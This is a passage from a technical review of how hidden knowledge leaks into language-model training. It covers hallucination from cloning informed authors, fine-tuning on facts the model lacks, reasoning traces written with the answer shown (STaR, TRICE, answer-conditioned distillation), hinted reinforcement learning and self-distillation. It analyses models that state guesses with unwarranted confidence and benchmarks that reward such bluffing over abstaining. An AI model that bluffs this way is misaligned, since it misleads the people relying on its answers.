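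To run the test on people, developers can follow Fischhoff's first experiment by hiding the outcome from some labellers, giving others a false one, and comparing their labels. But it may be impossible to hide the outcome from a language model. *Hindcast* (2026) defines the quantity of interest as the probability the model would have given before the outcome was known, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage by comparison with an otherwise identical model that never trained on the later text. Developers rarely have such a model. Even with a substitute, *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of forecasts based on central-bank statements, reports that the comparison needs more data than a macroeconomic series provides.

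Outcomes can be a good reason to change a label. If nobody knew the odds of the gamble at first, a reviewer who has seen 1,000 results has learned that it wins one time in twenty, and should lower the rating of every gamble equally. If the reviewer still rates the 50 winning gambles above the 950 losing ones, the difference reflects luck.

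## Text whose authors knew more than the model

Most of the text that language models learn from was written by people who knew more than they put on the page, even though they didn't intend it as a demonstration. An obituary writer gets the date of birth from the family, and the writer of a results section has already seen how the experiment came out. A model that learns to predict such text is cloning informed demonstrators on a very large scale.

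AI safety researchers have drawn two seemingly opposed conclusions from this. One is that predicting text can make a model more capable than the people who wrote it. The other is that predicting text trains the model to produce claims it lacks the information to support.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote "8633, 89, 97". A model predicts text from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to predict what comes next. For large numbers, factoring is vastly harder than multiplying. Hashes are a more extreme case. A hash function scrambles a text into a short code, and its designers try to make it infeasible to recover the text from the code. Anyone can produce a page that prints the code and then the text, but a model would have to break the function to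 predict the text.

Ordinary pages have some of the same structure. An author may spend days on a paragraph, while the model has a fixed amount of computation for each token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because the model has to predict which ones the author will make.

Getting better at any of this lowers a model's log-loss, even after the model has surpassed the author. So, as even critics of the argument accept, the training objective doesn't imply that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than humans.

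Critics dispute how much we can learn from this about real models. A loss function determines which predictions would score better, but a model with limited computation may never find them. Many people try to predict lottery numbers, and we learn little about their abilities from the difficulty of the task. Critics expect a model to use its capacity where it most improves its predictions. It might learn an author's systematic errors, perhaps by reproducing the reasoning that leads to them, and treat random slips as noise. Critics also object to the claim that prediction is a harder task than being human. They argue that brains predict sensory input, which is just as open-ended, so the comparison means little without specifying how well each task has to be done.

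One of their examples is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time on average by choosing moves at random.

The disagreement is sharpest where prediction is infeasible. In principle, a model can always lower its log-loss by giving the right text more probability, however tiny that probability is. In practice, training improves a model in small steps, and each step has to lower the loss. A model can learn factoring this way. For example, it can learn that the number after 89 must end in 7 because the product ends in 3. It can't learn to invert a good hash this way, because a nearly correct inversion helps it predict the text no more than a random one. A model that can't invert the hash will predict the text as if the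 code weren't there.

Another open question is whether a model reasons in order to predict what people will write, or whether it reasons by predicting the steps they would write down. One could ask a model directly how a news story will end, and separately have it predict what a person would write while thinking the story through. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take.

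### Copying the tone of someone who knows

The argument about unfounded assertions is that people who know a fact don't ask for it, so a clone trained on their text asks just as rarely and has to continue without the fact. The best it can do is average over what the author might have known. Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking one of the possible facts at random, weighted by how likely the model finds each one, and then writing as though that fact were established, with nothing in the output to mark where this happened.

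A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the opposite error. The clone looks up things it already knows, or holds back answers it could have given. The demonstrator and the model can also differ in skill. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a clone that is bad at arithmetic will also seldom use one.

Suppose a demonstrator would answer each of 100 factual questions correctly and without hedging. A model trained to imitate the demonstrator has learned 60 of the answers. On each of the other 40 questions, it gives equal probability to ten candidates, one of them correct. The demonstrator never wrote "I don't know", so the model gives those words almost no probability. It answers all 100 questions and gets about 64 right, 60 that it learned and about 4 by luck. The other answers, about 36, are false but stated in the same tone as the rest.

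Yet the model's probabilities can all be accurate. Suppose one of the 40 questions is where a certain chemist was born. The model gives the words "She was born in" a probability near 1, because the demonstrator always starts that way. It then gives each of ten towns a probability of 0.1. Over many such questions, a town with a probability of 0.1 is right one time in ten, so the model is calibrated. But the reader sees only "She was born in Leeds", without the probability. The word "perhaps" would express the doubt, but the model correctly gives it a low probability too, because the demonstrator had no doubts.

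Now suppose the demonstrator knows only 40 of the 100 answers and writes "I don't know" for the rest, and that the model can't tell from a question which kind it is. The model will then answer 40% of everything. It withholds 36 of the 60 answers it knows and guesses at 16 of the 40 it doesn't. (If it can tell which questions the demonstrator would know, it copies that pattern instead, which still isn't the pattern of its own knowledge.)

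### Why calibrated models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a result close to this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible falsehood that a model produces. Their bound depends on the singleton rate $s$, the fraction of training examples whose question gets an answer only once in the whole training set. Facts that appear once are a good guide to how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate is no lower than

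$$s-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and $N$ is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. But the correction terms matter for small datasets. If $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million.

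They expect $\delta$ to be small after ordinary next-token training. If a model gave too much total probability to the outputs it favours, scaling those probabilities down would lower its log-loss, so training would tend to do that. A model could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed list and otherwise writing "I don't know", but it would then write "I don't know" more often than the people who wrote its training text did, which would make it miscalibrated in this sense.

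The proof also constructs a calibrated learner, the clone from the 100 questions, that nearly reaches the bound. On a question it has never seen answered, it abstains exactly as often as the authors would have and otherwise picks an answer at random.

Later training could change this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Scored this way on the 100 questions, the bluffing model gets 64 and a model that abstains when it doesn't know gets 60. They propose telling the model in the instructions that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which makes answering worthwhile only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$. At $t=0.5$ the penalty is one point, so the bluffing model drops to 28 and the abstaining model stays at 60.

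### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument about informed demonstrators to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder reported. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*. A model that already has the answer from its earlier training learns to give answers it has. If the data also include a question about the title of the Han Solo film, and the model doesn't have that answer, it learns to produce an answer anyway. The people who write the data can't avoid this, because they don't know which answers the model has. Schulman predicted the same problem for small models that learn from ChatGPT's output. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that such a model may also learn to abstain when it has an answer that ChatGPT lacked.

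Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning as the remedy, since made-up answers are usually wrong and would earn low scores. Whether they do depends on the scoring, as the 64 points for bluffing show. A reader of Goldberg's post also objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, had found that the models made things up less after supervised fine-tuning, then more again after reinforcement learning from human ratings. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of such ratings as still debated.

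Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did no harm if training stopped at the best moment, before the model had learned most of them. With half the facts unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at that point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. With all the facts unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably answered. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the fine-tuning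 data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers without grounds.

They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer reduced that accuracy. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong, so abstaining removed about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 right ones.

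### Bluffing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the drop in accuracy on facts the model had known, about 15 points, and then questioned the explanation that the model learns a habit of answering without grounds. If it does, it shouldn't matter what the new facts are about. They invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented places had names like "Bergadena" and by at most 4 when they had codes. With 10,000 facts, making the codes gradually more name-like increased the drop from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

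Penalizing the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself reduced the original 15-point drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. This is good evidence that most of the damage comes from interference, where storing "Bergadena is in Greece" disturbs what the model has stored about Milan.

The result doesn't refute the argument about informed demonstrators, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on questions that the model had been able to answer before, and the argument is about the other 40. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study of unfamiliar questions by Kang and colleagues (2024). It found that when a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, its response resembles those that the fine-tuning data paired with unfamiliar questions, as one would expect of a clone.

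Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed information from real fine-tuning data that the human writers knew but the model didn't. They broke 3,468 human-written responses into claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one when asked in several ways. Another model then rewrote the responses without the claims the base model couldn't recall. The table shows how the fine-tuned models performed when writing biographies of 500 people.

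| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Without claims the model couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Mostly written by the base model itself | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |

In the second row, which looks best, the model refused half the biographies and produced half as many true claims. The rewriting step could also turn a response into a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse directly from the training data. The third row, an older method, is cleaner evidence because the model refused almost nothing and made as many true claims as before. Its results imply about a third fewer unsupported claims. The last row also makes sense, because the base model learned to write by predicting text by informed authors, and its own biographies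 already contain bluffs.

### Can the model work it out?

The two arguments describe the same training objective. Which one applies to a given token depends on whether the model can work out the missing fact from the text so far, with the knowledge and computation it has. If it can, training rewards it for learning to do so, and the confident tone it learns from the author becomes justified. Otherwise, it still learns the confident tone but can't work out the fact.

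A model can work out the factors of 8633, but not a chemist's unpublished birthplace, since nothing on the page determines it. The factors of a 600-digit number are an intermediate case. The number determines them completely, and a perfect reasoner with unlimited time would find them, but a model that can't will print plausible digits, just as it prints a plausible town for the birthplace. Asking what a perfect reasoner could justify is therefore too generous a test here. Kalai and colleagues also list computational hardness as a cause of error, using the example of decrypting a coded message.

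Even on trivial questions, a model's accuracy can depend on how much computation it can do before answering. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. But training text rarely includes such intermediate steps. When a page goes straight from 8633 to its factor 89, any factoring has to happen inside the network before the next token.

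A stronger model may know what a weaker model could only bluff, so the boundary between bluffing and knowledge also moves as models improve. But training on text that lists a number's factors teaches a model to state factors without hedging from the start, whether or not it ever learns to find them. The opening line of a published proof can be a similar borderline case, since the problem may determine that line in principle even if the author needed weeks to find it.

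## Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

Mathematicians normally search for a proof, then leave the search out of what they publish. Developers of reasoning models can get similar text much faster by showing a model the answer and having it write reasoning that leads to it. They want these traces most for problems the model can't solve on its own.

### The extra step in STaR

The best-known recipe is that of Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner). It needs problems with known answers but no worked solutions, and it repeats four steps:

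1. The model reads about ten worked examples, then writes a trace and an answer for every training problem.
2. A correctness filter keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer, and the model writes another trace. The filter keeps this one too if it ends in that answer.
4. Fine-tuning on all the kept traces, with the hints deleted from the prompts, produces the model for the next round.

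Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. Without it the loop eventually stalls, because a problem the model never solves supplies no text to train on. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, getting one successful trace without showing it the answer takes 10,000 attempts on average, whereas one attempt may be enough with the answer in the prompt.

They tested the recipe on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Rationalization raised its accuracy on commonsense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and even when shown the answer, the model produced usable traces for just another 0.5% of the training problems. Rationalization helped most on addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

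Addition is a special case because the model had to write out each digit and carry in a fixed format. Only one trace is correct, and seeing the sum can't change what that trace contains. Most problems allow many traces that end in the right answer, and some of these are much better to learn from than others. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the commonsense traces that passed the filter merely asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked about.

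### Why the filter stops working

Call the problem $x$, its answer $y$ and a trace $z$, and let $p(z|x)$ be the probability that the model writes $z$ when it sees only the problem. If each trace ends in a definite answer, the model's chance of being right, $p(y|x)$, is the sum of $p(z|x)$ over all traces that end in $y$. Sampling without the answer and then filtering gives each of those traces the probability

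$$p(z|x,y)=\frac{p(z|x)}{p(y|x)}$$

and every other trace zero. This is Bayes' rule, so the kept traces are draws from the true posterior, meaning the distribution of what the model writes on the occasions when it turns out to be right.

The posterior is also what training needs. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, use the identity

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y|x)=\sum_z p_\theta(z|x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(z|x),$$

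where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers and $\nabla_\theta$ for the direction in which to change them. The left side is the direction that most quickly makes the model more likely to be right. The right side is the average direction that makes posterior traces more likely, which is what fine-tuning on the kept traces follows. (The identity holds for the current model, so after a while the traces go stale.)

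A model that has the answer in its prompt samples its reasoning from a distribution $q(z|x,y)$, which conditions on the same facts as the posterior but need not equal it.

Suppose a model leaps to an answer in half of its reasoning traces and derives one in the other half. When it can't see the correct answer, the leaps are right 1% of the time and the derivations 40%. Out of 1,000 traces, a filter that keeps only those with correct answers would keep 5 leaps and 200 derivations, so 2.4% of the kept traces would be leaps. If the model is shown the answer and still leaps half the time, but every trace ends correctly, the filter removes nothing and leaps make up 50% of the training set.

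A student that copies the first set leaps 2.4% of the time, and if its leaps and derivations are as reliable as before, it gets 39% of new problems right. A student that copies the second set gets 20.5% right, the same as the original model. If seeing the answer makes the model leap 80% of the time, the student's accuracy drops to 8.8%.

A correctness filter checks only the final answer. It removes bad reasoning only because bad reasoning tends to produce wrong answers, and that stops being true when the writer can see the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues saw a mild version of this even in addition. Mistakes in the working nearly always led to a wrong sum, but they did so less reliably when the model had been given the correct sum.

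The posterior doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. If the problem offers five options, a leap succeeds 20% of the time, and a third of the kept traces are leaps. On a hard problem where derivations succeed once in a thousand attempts and leaps once in a hundred, the filter keeps ten leaps for every derivation. Answer-blind sampling therefore works worst on the problems where people are tempted to show the answer.

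### Reweighting, and how it failed

In principle one can use the answer-shown traces and correct for where they came from. Each trace that ends in the right answer gets the weight

$$w(z)=\frac{p(z|x)}{q(z|x,y)},$$

so a trace counts for less if the model would hardly have written it unaided. In the example, this amounts to a weight of 0.01 for each leap and 0.4 for each derivation. The 500 leaps then count as 5 and the 500 derivations as 200, and the share of leaps is back at 2.4%.

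Phan and colleagues tried this with a guide, a model that sees the answer and learns to write traces for a student that doesn't. In some runs the traces shrank until they were empty. The weight of a trace is a product with one factor per token, and most of the factors are slightly below 1. If each were 0.99, a trace of 100 tokens would have a weight of 0.37 and one of 500 tokens a weight of 0.007, so short traces win unless they are much less likely to be right. (Rare traces with huge weights balance this out in theory, but a small sample usually contains none.)

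Careful tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but the guide then wrote the reasoning it would have written without the answer, mistakes included, and pasted in the right answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide and the answer-blind model was 0.61 for all the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer. The weights had pushed the guide to reason as if it hadn't seen the answer, and it did so without making the reasoning lead to that answer.

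Their own method, TRICE, uses the answer-shown trace only as a stopgap. It stores one trace per problem, which the model may initially write with the answer in view. In each training step, the model also attempts the problem without seeing the answer, and a correct attempt replaces the stored trace. Answer-shown text therefore disappears from the training set as the model improves, soonest on the easiest problems. A refinement lets the method learn from wrong attempts too.

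With PaLM 2-M, a Google model, TRICE averaged 72.8% on 27 difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 62.0% for STaR and 64.6% for plain sampling without the answer, followed by a filter. On grade-school mathematics, the plain method did best at 77.9%, ahead of TRICE at 74.7% and STaR at 53.5%. These results are weak evidence about how much harm showing the answer does, because Phan and colleagues attribute STaR's results mainly to repeated training on one fixed set of traces, which the model memorised. They regard its use of traces written with the answer shown as a minor difference.

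Some later work argues that conditioning on the answer improves the reasoning. *RAVR* (2025) starts from the observation that explaining why something is the answer is often easier than finding it. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) prove as a lemma that, on average, an explanation written with the answer in view is at least as likely to lead to the right answer as an ordinary trace. Let $f(z)$ be the chance that trace $z$ leads to the right answer. Its average over ordinary traces is $E[f]$, and its average over the posterior is $E[f^2]/E[f]$, which can't be smaller. In the example, the two averages are 20.5% and 39%.

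This is a fact about the posterior, and it doesn't necessarily apply to what a model writes when the answer is in its prompt. In the version with 80% leaps, the average is 8.8%. So a proof can't settle the dispute, which depends on what models do when they see the answer.

### What showing the answer costs

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, the same mathematics problems with two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, while the other added the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The model wrote two traces per problem with each prompt, and the researchers discarded every trace with a wrong final answer. That left 935 problems with a correct trace of each kind. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces, with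 identical settings, and tested the copies on new problems without giving them the answers.

| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-shown student |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad mathematics) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
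| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The figures are percentages correct, averaged over three training runs. For the programs, the students trained instead on 379 matched coding problems, with a reference solution as the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training. Training on its own answer-blind traces left that score unchanged, while training on its answer-shown traces lowered it by 16 points. The penalty was zero on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest.

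Neither multiple-choice difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues say this is because such tests need little derivation. That seems plausible, but both students had trained only on mathematics, so the results don't show what would happen if they trained on multiple-choice traces written with the answer shown.

Length doesn't explain the penalty. The answer-shown traces were about 5,800 characters shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart, keeping the right answer at the end. Another student trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0.

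The wording of the prompt mattered far more. Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. When the prompt told the model to derive the solution first and state the answer only at the end, the penalty on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", it fell to 1.3 and 0.7. The students for these two instructions were trained under a slightly different set-up, in which an answer-blind student scored 96.2 in a single run, so their true penalty may be nearer 2 points. Either way, a model writes much better training text when it can see the answer but isn't instructed to reach it.

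### One line near the beginning

Lee and colleagues measured how traces change when the model has to reach a given answer. Their answer-first rate is the share of traces that mention the right answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. It was 26.6% for answer-blind traces and 47.4% for answer-shown ones. Answer-blind traces can also mention the right answer early, for instance when the model makes a quick guess.

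They then split the 935 answer-shown traces into the 438 where the answer appears early and the 497 where it doesn't, and trained a student on each group. The problems in the two groups might differ, so they also trained two students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems, split the same way.

| Problems | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-shown traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-shown trace states the answer early | 94.0 | 64.2 |
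| Answer-shown trace does not | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The early group loses 29.8 points and the late group loses 8.6. These figures come from single runs; over three runs, the difference between the two losses averaged 16.9 points instead of 21.2. A filter for early answers would only partly fix the problem, because the late group also loses points.

Lee and colleagues also edited the early traces, deleting only the line that first states the answer, typically 302 characters or 1.4% of the trace. The student's score rose from 64.2 to 88.8, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points.

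Most of the text in these traces seems to have been fairly harmless once the announcement of the answer was removed, which is surprising if one thinks of an answer-shown trace as fake reasoning throughout. The announcement may do so much damage because the student has to guess the number it announces, then reasons as though the guess were correct, since the early number was always right in training. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

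The answer-shown student picked up the habit. On MATH-500, where it saw no answers, it stated its own final answer early in 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. Part of that gap came from length, since the answer-shown student's traces were a fifth longer. Over a fixed number of characters, the gap on those problems was only 2 to 4 points.

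The answer-shown student also produced no readable answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both finished, it still scored 7 to 10 points lower, depending on the run. Although it had trained on shorter traces, it wrote traces about 29% longer than the answer-blind student's. This may be because a writer who knows the answer can stop on reaching it, while the student has no such signal.

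### Predicting the damage, and the limits of the evidence

The effect varies widely between models. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other models, each learning from its own traces, and compared each model's penalty with how much its answer-first rate rose when they gave it the answer.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Penalty on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
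| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The correlation across the eight models is 0.96 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.99). Lee and colleagues recorded predictions beforehand for four of the models, including penalties of 17.4 for Llama-Nemotron-8B and 24.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, where the fit was worst. Measuring the rate requires no training, so a developer can check a few hundred traces before paying to train a student. But six of the eight penalties come from single runs. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had by far the largest rise, 45.5 points, and both of its students fell below 5% accuracy, so Lee and colleagues left it out.

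Answer-shown traces also harm students that didn't write them. A Qwen3-8B student lost 14.8 points with traces by Llama-Nemotron-8B and 10.2 with traces by GLM-Z1-9B. A Qwen3-1.7B student that learned from Qwen3-8B's traces lost 6.9 points on average, but the losses in its three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

The model could already solve the matched problems without seeing the answer, so it didn't need to be shown the answer to them. Lee and colleagues therefore also imitated STaR by combining the correct answer-blind traces with answer-shown traces for the problems the model had failed. Adding the answer-shown traces lowered the student's score from 95.2 to 91.2 with Qwen3-8B, and from 92.2 to 90.7 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The extra problems didn't make up for the harm caused by how the model had written their solutions.

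This doesn't contradict STaR's original gains. GPT-J solved only about 3% of the grade-school problems before training, so it had little reasoning ability to lose. Even among Lee and colleagues' models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6 to 82.4 when it trained on answer-shown traces alone, though it would have reached 89.7 with answer-blind ones. Answer-shown traces can therefore be better than no traces but much less useful than those the model wrote without seeing the answer. All these models have at most 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much answer-shown traces would hurt larger models.

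Answer-shown traces did better where the reasoning consists of finding facts in documents supplied with the question. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained Qwen3-8B on questions that each require several passages. A student trained on STaR-style traces answered 51.0% of test questions exactly right, against 42.6% for one trained only on its own correct traces. It also scored higher on two similar tests, but 4 points lower on a fourth, which used long texts and multiple-choice questions. Knowing the answer helps a writer pick out the relevant passages, and the student has the same passages, so it can often justify the same steps. However, the STaR-style training set also covers questions that the student had failed, and the gain may come from this wider coverage.

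### Checks, rewards and partial hints

A known answer can tell a model what to argue for, but it can also serve as a check on the model's reasoning. In *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026), a teacher model first drafts an answer with brief steps. Separate prompts then ask it to derive each step from the problem and only afterwards compare the result with the draft. The paper illustrates the difference between explaining and deriving an answer with $\sqrt{(x-1)^2}=2$. A model asked to explain the answer $x=3$ can substitute 3 and confirm that it works, whereas a model asked to derive the answer should also find $x=-1$. Students trained on the derived solutions beat students trained on explanations of the answer in all 16 comparisons. Part of this gain may come from the extra detail, since the method also asks about every step separately. The draft answer comes from the teacher and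 may be wrong.

The answer can also serve as a reward, as in reinforcement learning from checked answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores attempt $i$ by

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Attempts with a positive score become more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing, so the difficulty that led to rationalization comes back. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, given 32 attempts per problem, solved fewer than half the problems in a common training set even once.

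To help a model learn from hard problems, Qu and colleagues show it the start of a human-written solution. For each problem, they find the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once. The model then practises on the problem both with and without this opening. It is trained to continue from the human text but never to reproduce it, and the reward depends on the model's own final answer. They tested this method on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row.

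| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of 16 | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| Reward only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Reward with partial hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| Imitation of the full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 |

The last two rows use the same solutions in different ways. As a starting point they helped, and as text to copy they made the model much worse on problems it could handle before. (The hard problems are the training problems themselves, so AIME is the fairer test of what carries over.)

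Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps a model solve problems without one because the model learns how to finish from a promising position, and then only needs to reach a similar position by itself. When they tested this by forbidding the model to restate or rework any part of the hint, it did better with hints and worse without them. The model seems to connect the given steps to the bare problem by going back over those steps.

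Results also depend on how much of the answer is revealed. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) let a model see the answer, explain it, and reduce the explanation to a hint that names the knowledge needed. The hint is given only when all attempts at a problem have failed. For three small models, this raised the average score on six tests by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary GRPO. Results got worse as the hints gave away more of the answer, and revealing the answer itself lowered performance. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise helps only on problems the model has failed unaided, starting with a small first portion of the reference solution. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from correct traces collected earlier, and also uses them as starting points without training on them.

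Explanations of a known answer can still work as training text for weak models. Zhou and colleagues had models with 3 billion parameters explain the right answer, then trained them on the explanations alongside GRPO. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, the model found the right answer within four attempts 23% of the time, compared with 12% when human-written solutions replaced the explanations. They attribute the difference to the explanations being closer to what the model would write anyway. Lee and colleagues made a different comparison, between traces written with the answer shown and correct traces written without it. A weak model produces few correct traces without seeing the answer on the hardest problems.

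Hints raise the same statistical problem as rationalization, because the model practises with one prompt and has to perform with another. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, apply the correction that Phan and colleagues tried, and multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ unaided and $q$ with the hint, they prove that whole traces then get these average weights:

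$$\text{successes: }\frac{p}{q},\qquad\text{failures: }\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.5$, a success counts for 0.02 and a failure for 1.98. The model gets little credit for a solution it would rarely have found alone, and a heavy penalty for failing even with help. This approach improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by an average of 3.9 points over GRPO across mathematics tests. With models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, uncorrected hints did worse than no hints, but corrected hints still helped.

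On the hardest problems, where $p$ approaches zero, the correction shrinks the weight on every success toward zero, so the model learns almost entirely from which hinted attempts failed. Qu and colleagues leave their hints uncorrected, so these successes get full credit, but their method relies on the model to reach, unaided, the point where the hint ended.

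## Teachers that see the solution while the student works

Privileged self-distillation takes the hint out of the student's prompt. The student writes its whole attempt from the problem alone, and a copy of the same model that can see the solution scores every token. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the best-known version, on-policy self-distillation or OPSD ("on-policy" means that the student trains on its own text). It works as follows:

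1. The student gets a problem and writes a response of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, gets the problem, a worked solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. A program then feeds it the student's response. The teacher writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

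If $x$ is the problem, $c$ the solution, $y$ the student's response and $y_{<n}$ the part of it before token $n$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\,|\,x,c,y_{<n})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<n})\big),$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher and $p_S$ the student. Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the divergence, because connectives and other words of style otherwise drown out the mathematics. (The cap has a strange side effect, which comes up below.)

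When a student's 1,000-token attempt fails, OPSD gives the student a target for each token, whereas GRPO gives it a single score for the whole attempt. Like DAgger with an informed expert, OPSD guards against self-delusion but doesn't close the imitation gap.

Within days, Hübotter and colleagues proposed a similar method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Its teacher can see feedback instead of a reference solution. If the student's program crashes, the teacher gets the error message and then scores the program that caused it. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works in the area that OPSD opened.

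The early results looked good. The table shows the average percentage correct on three olympiad-level tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (a student tournament).

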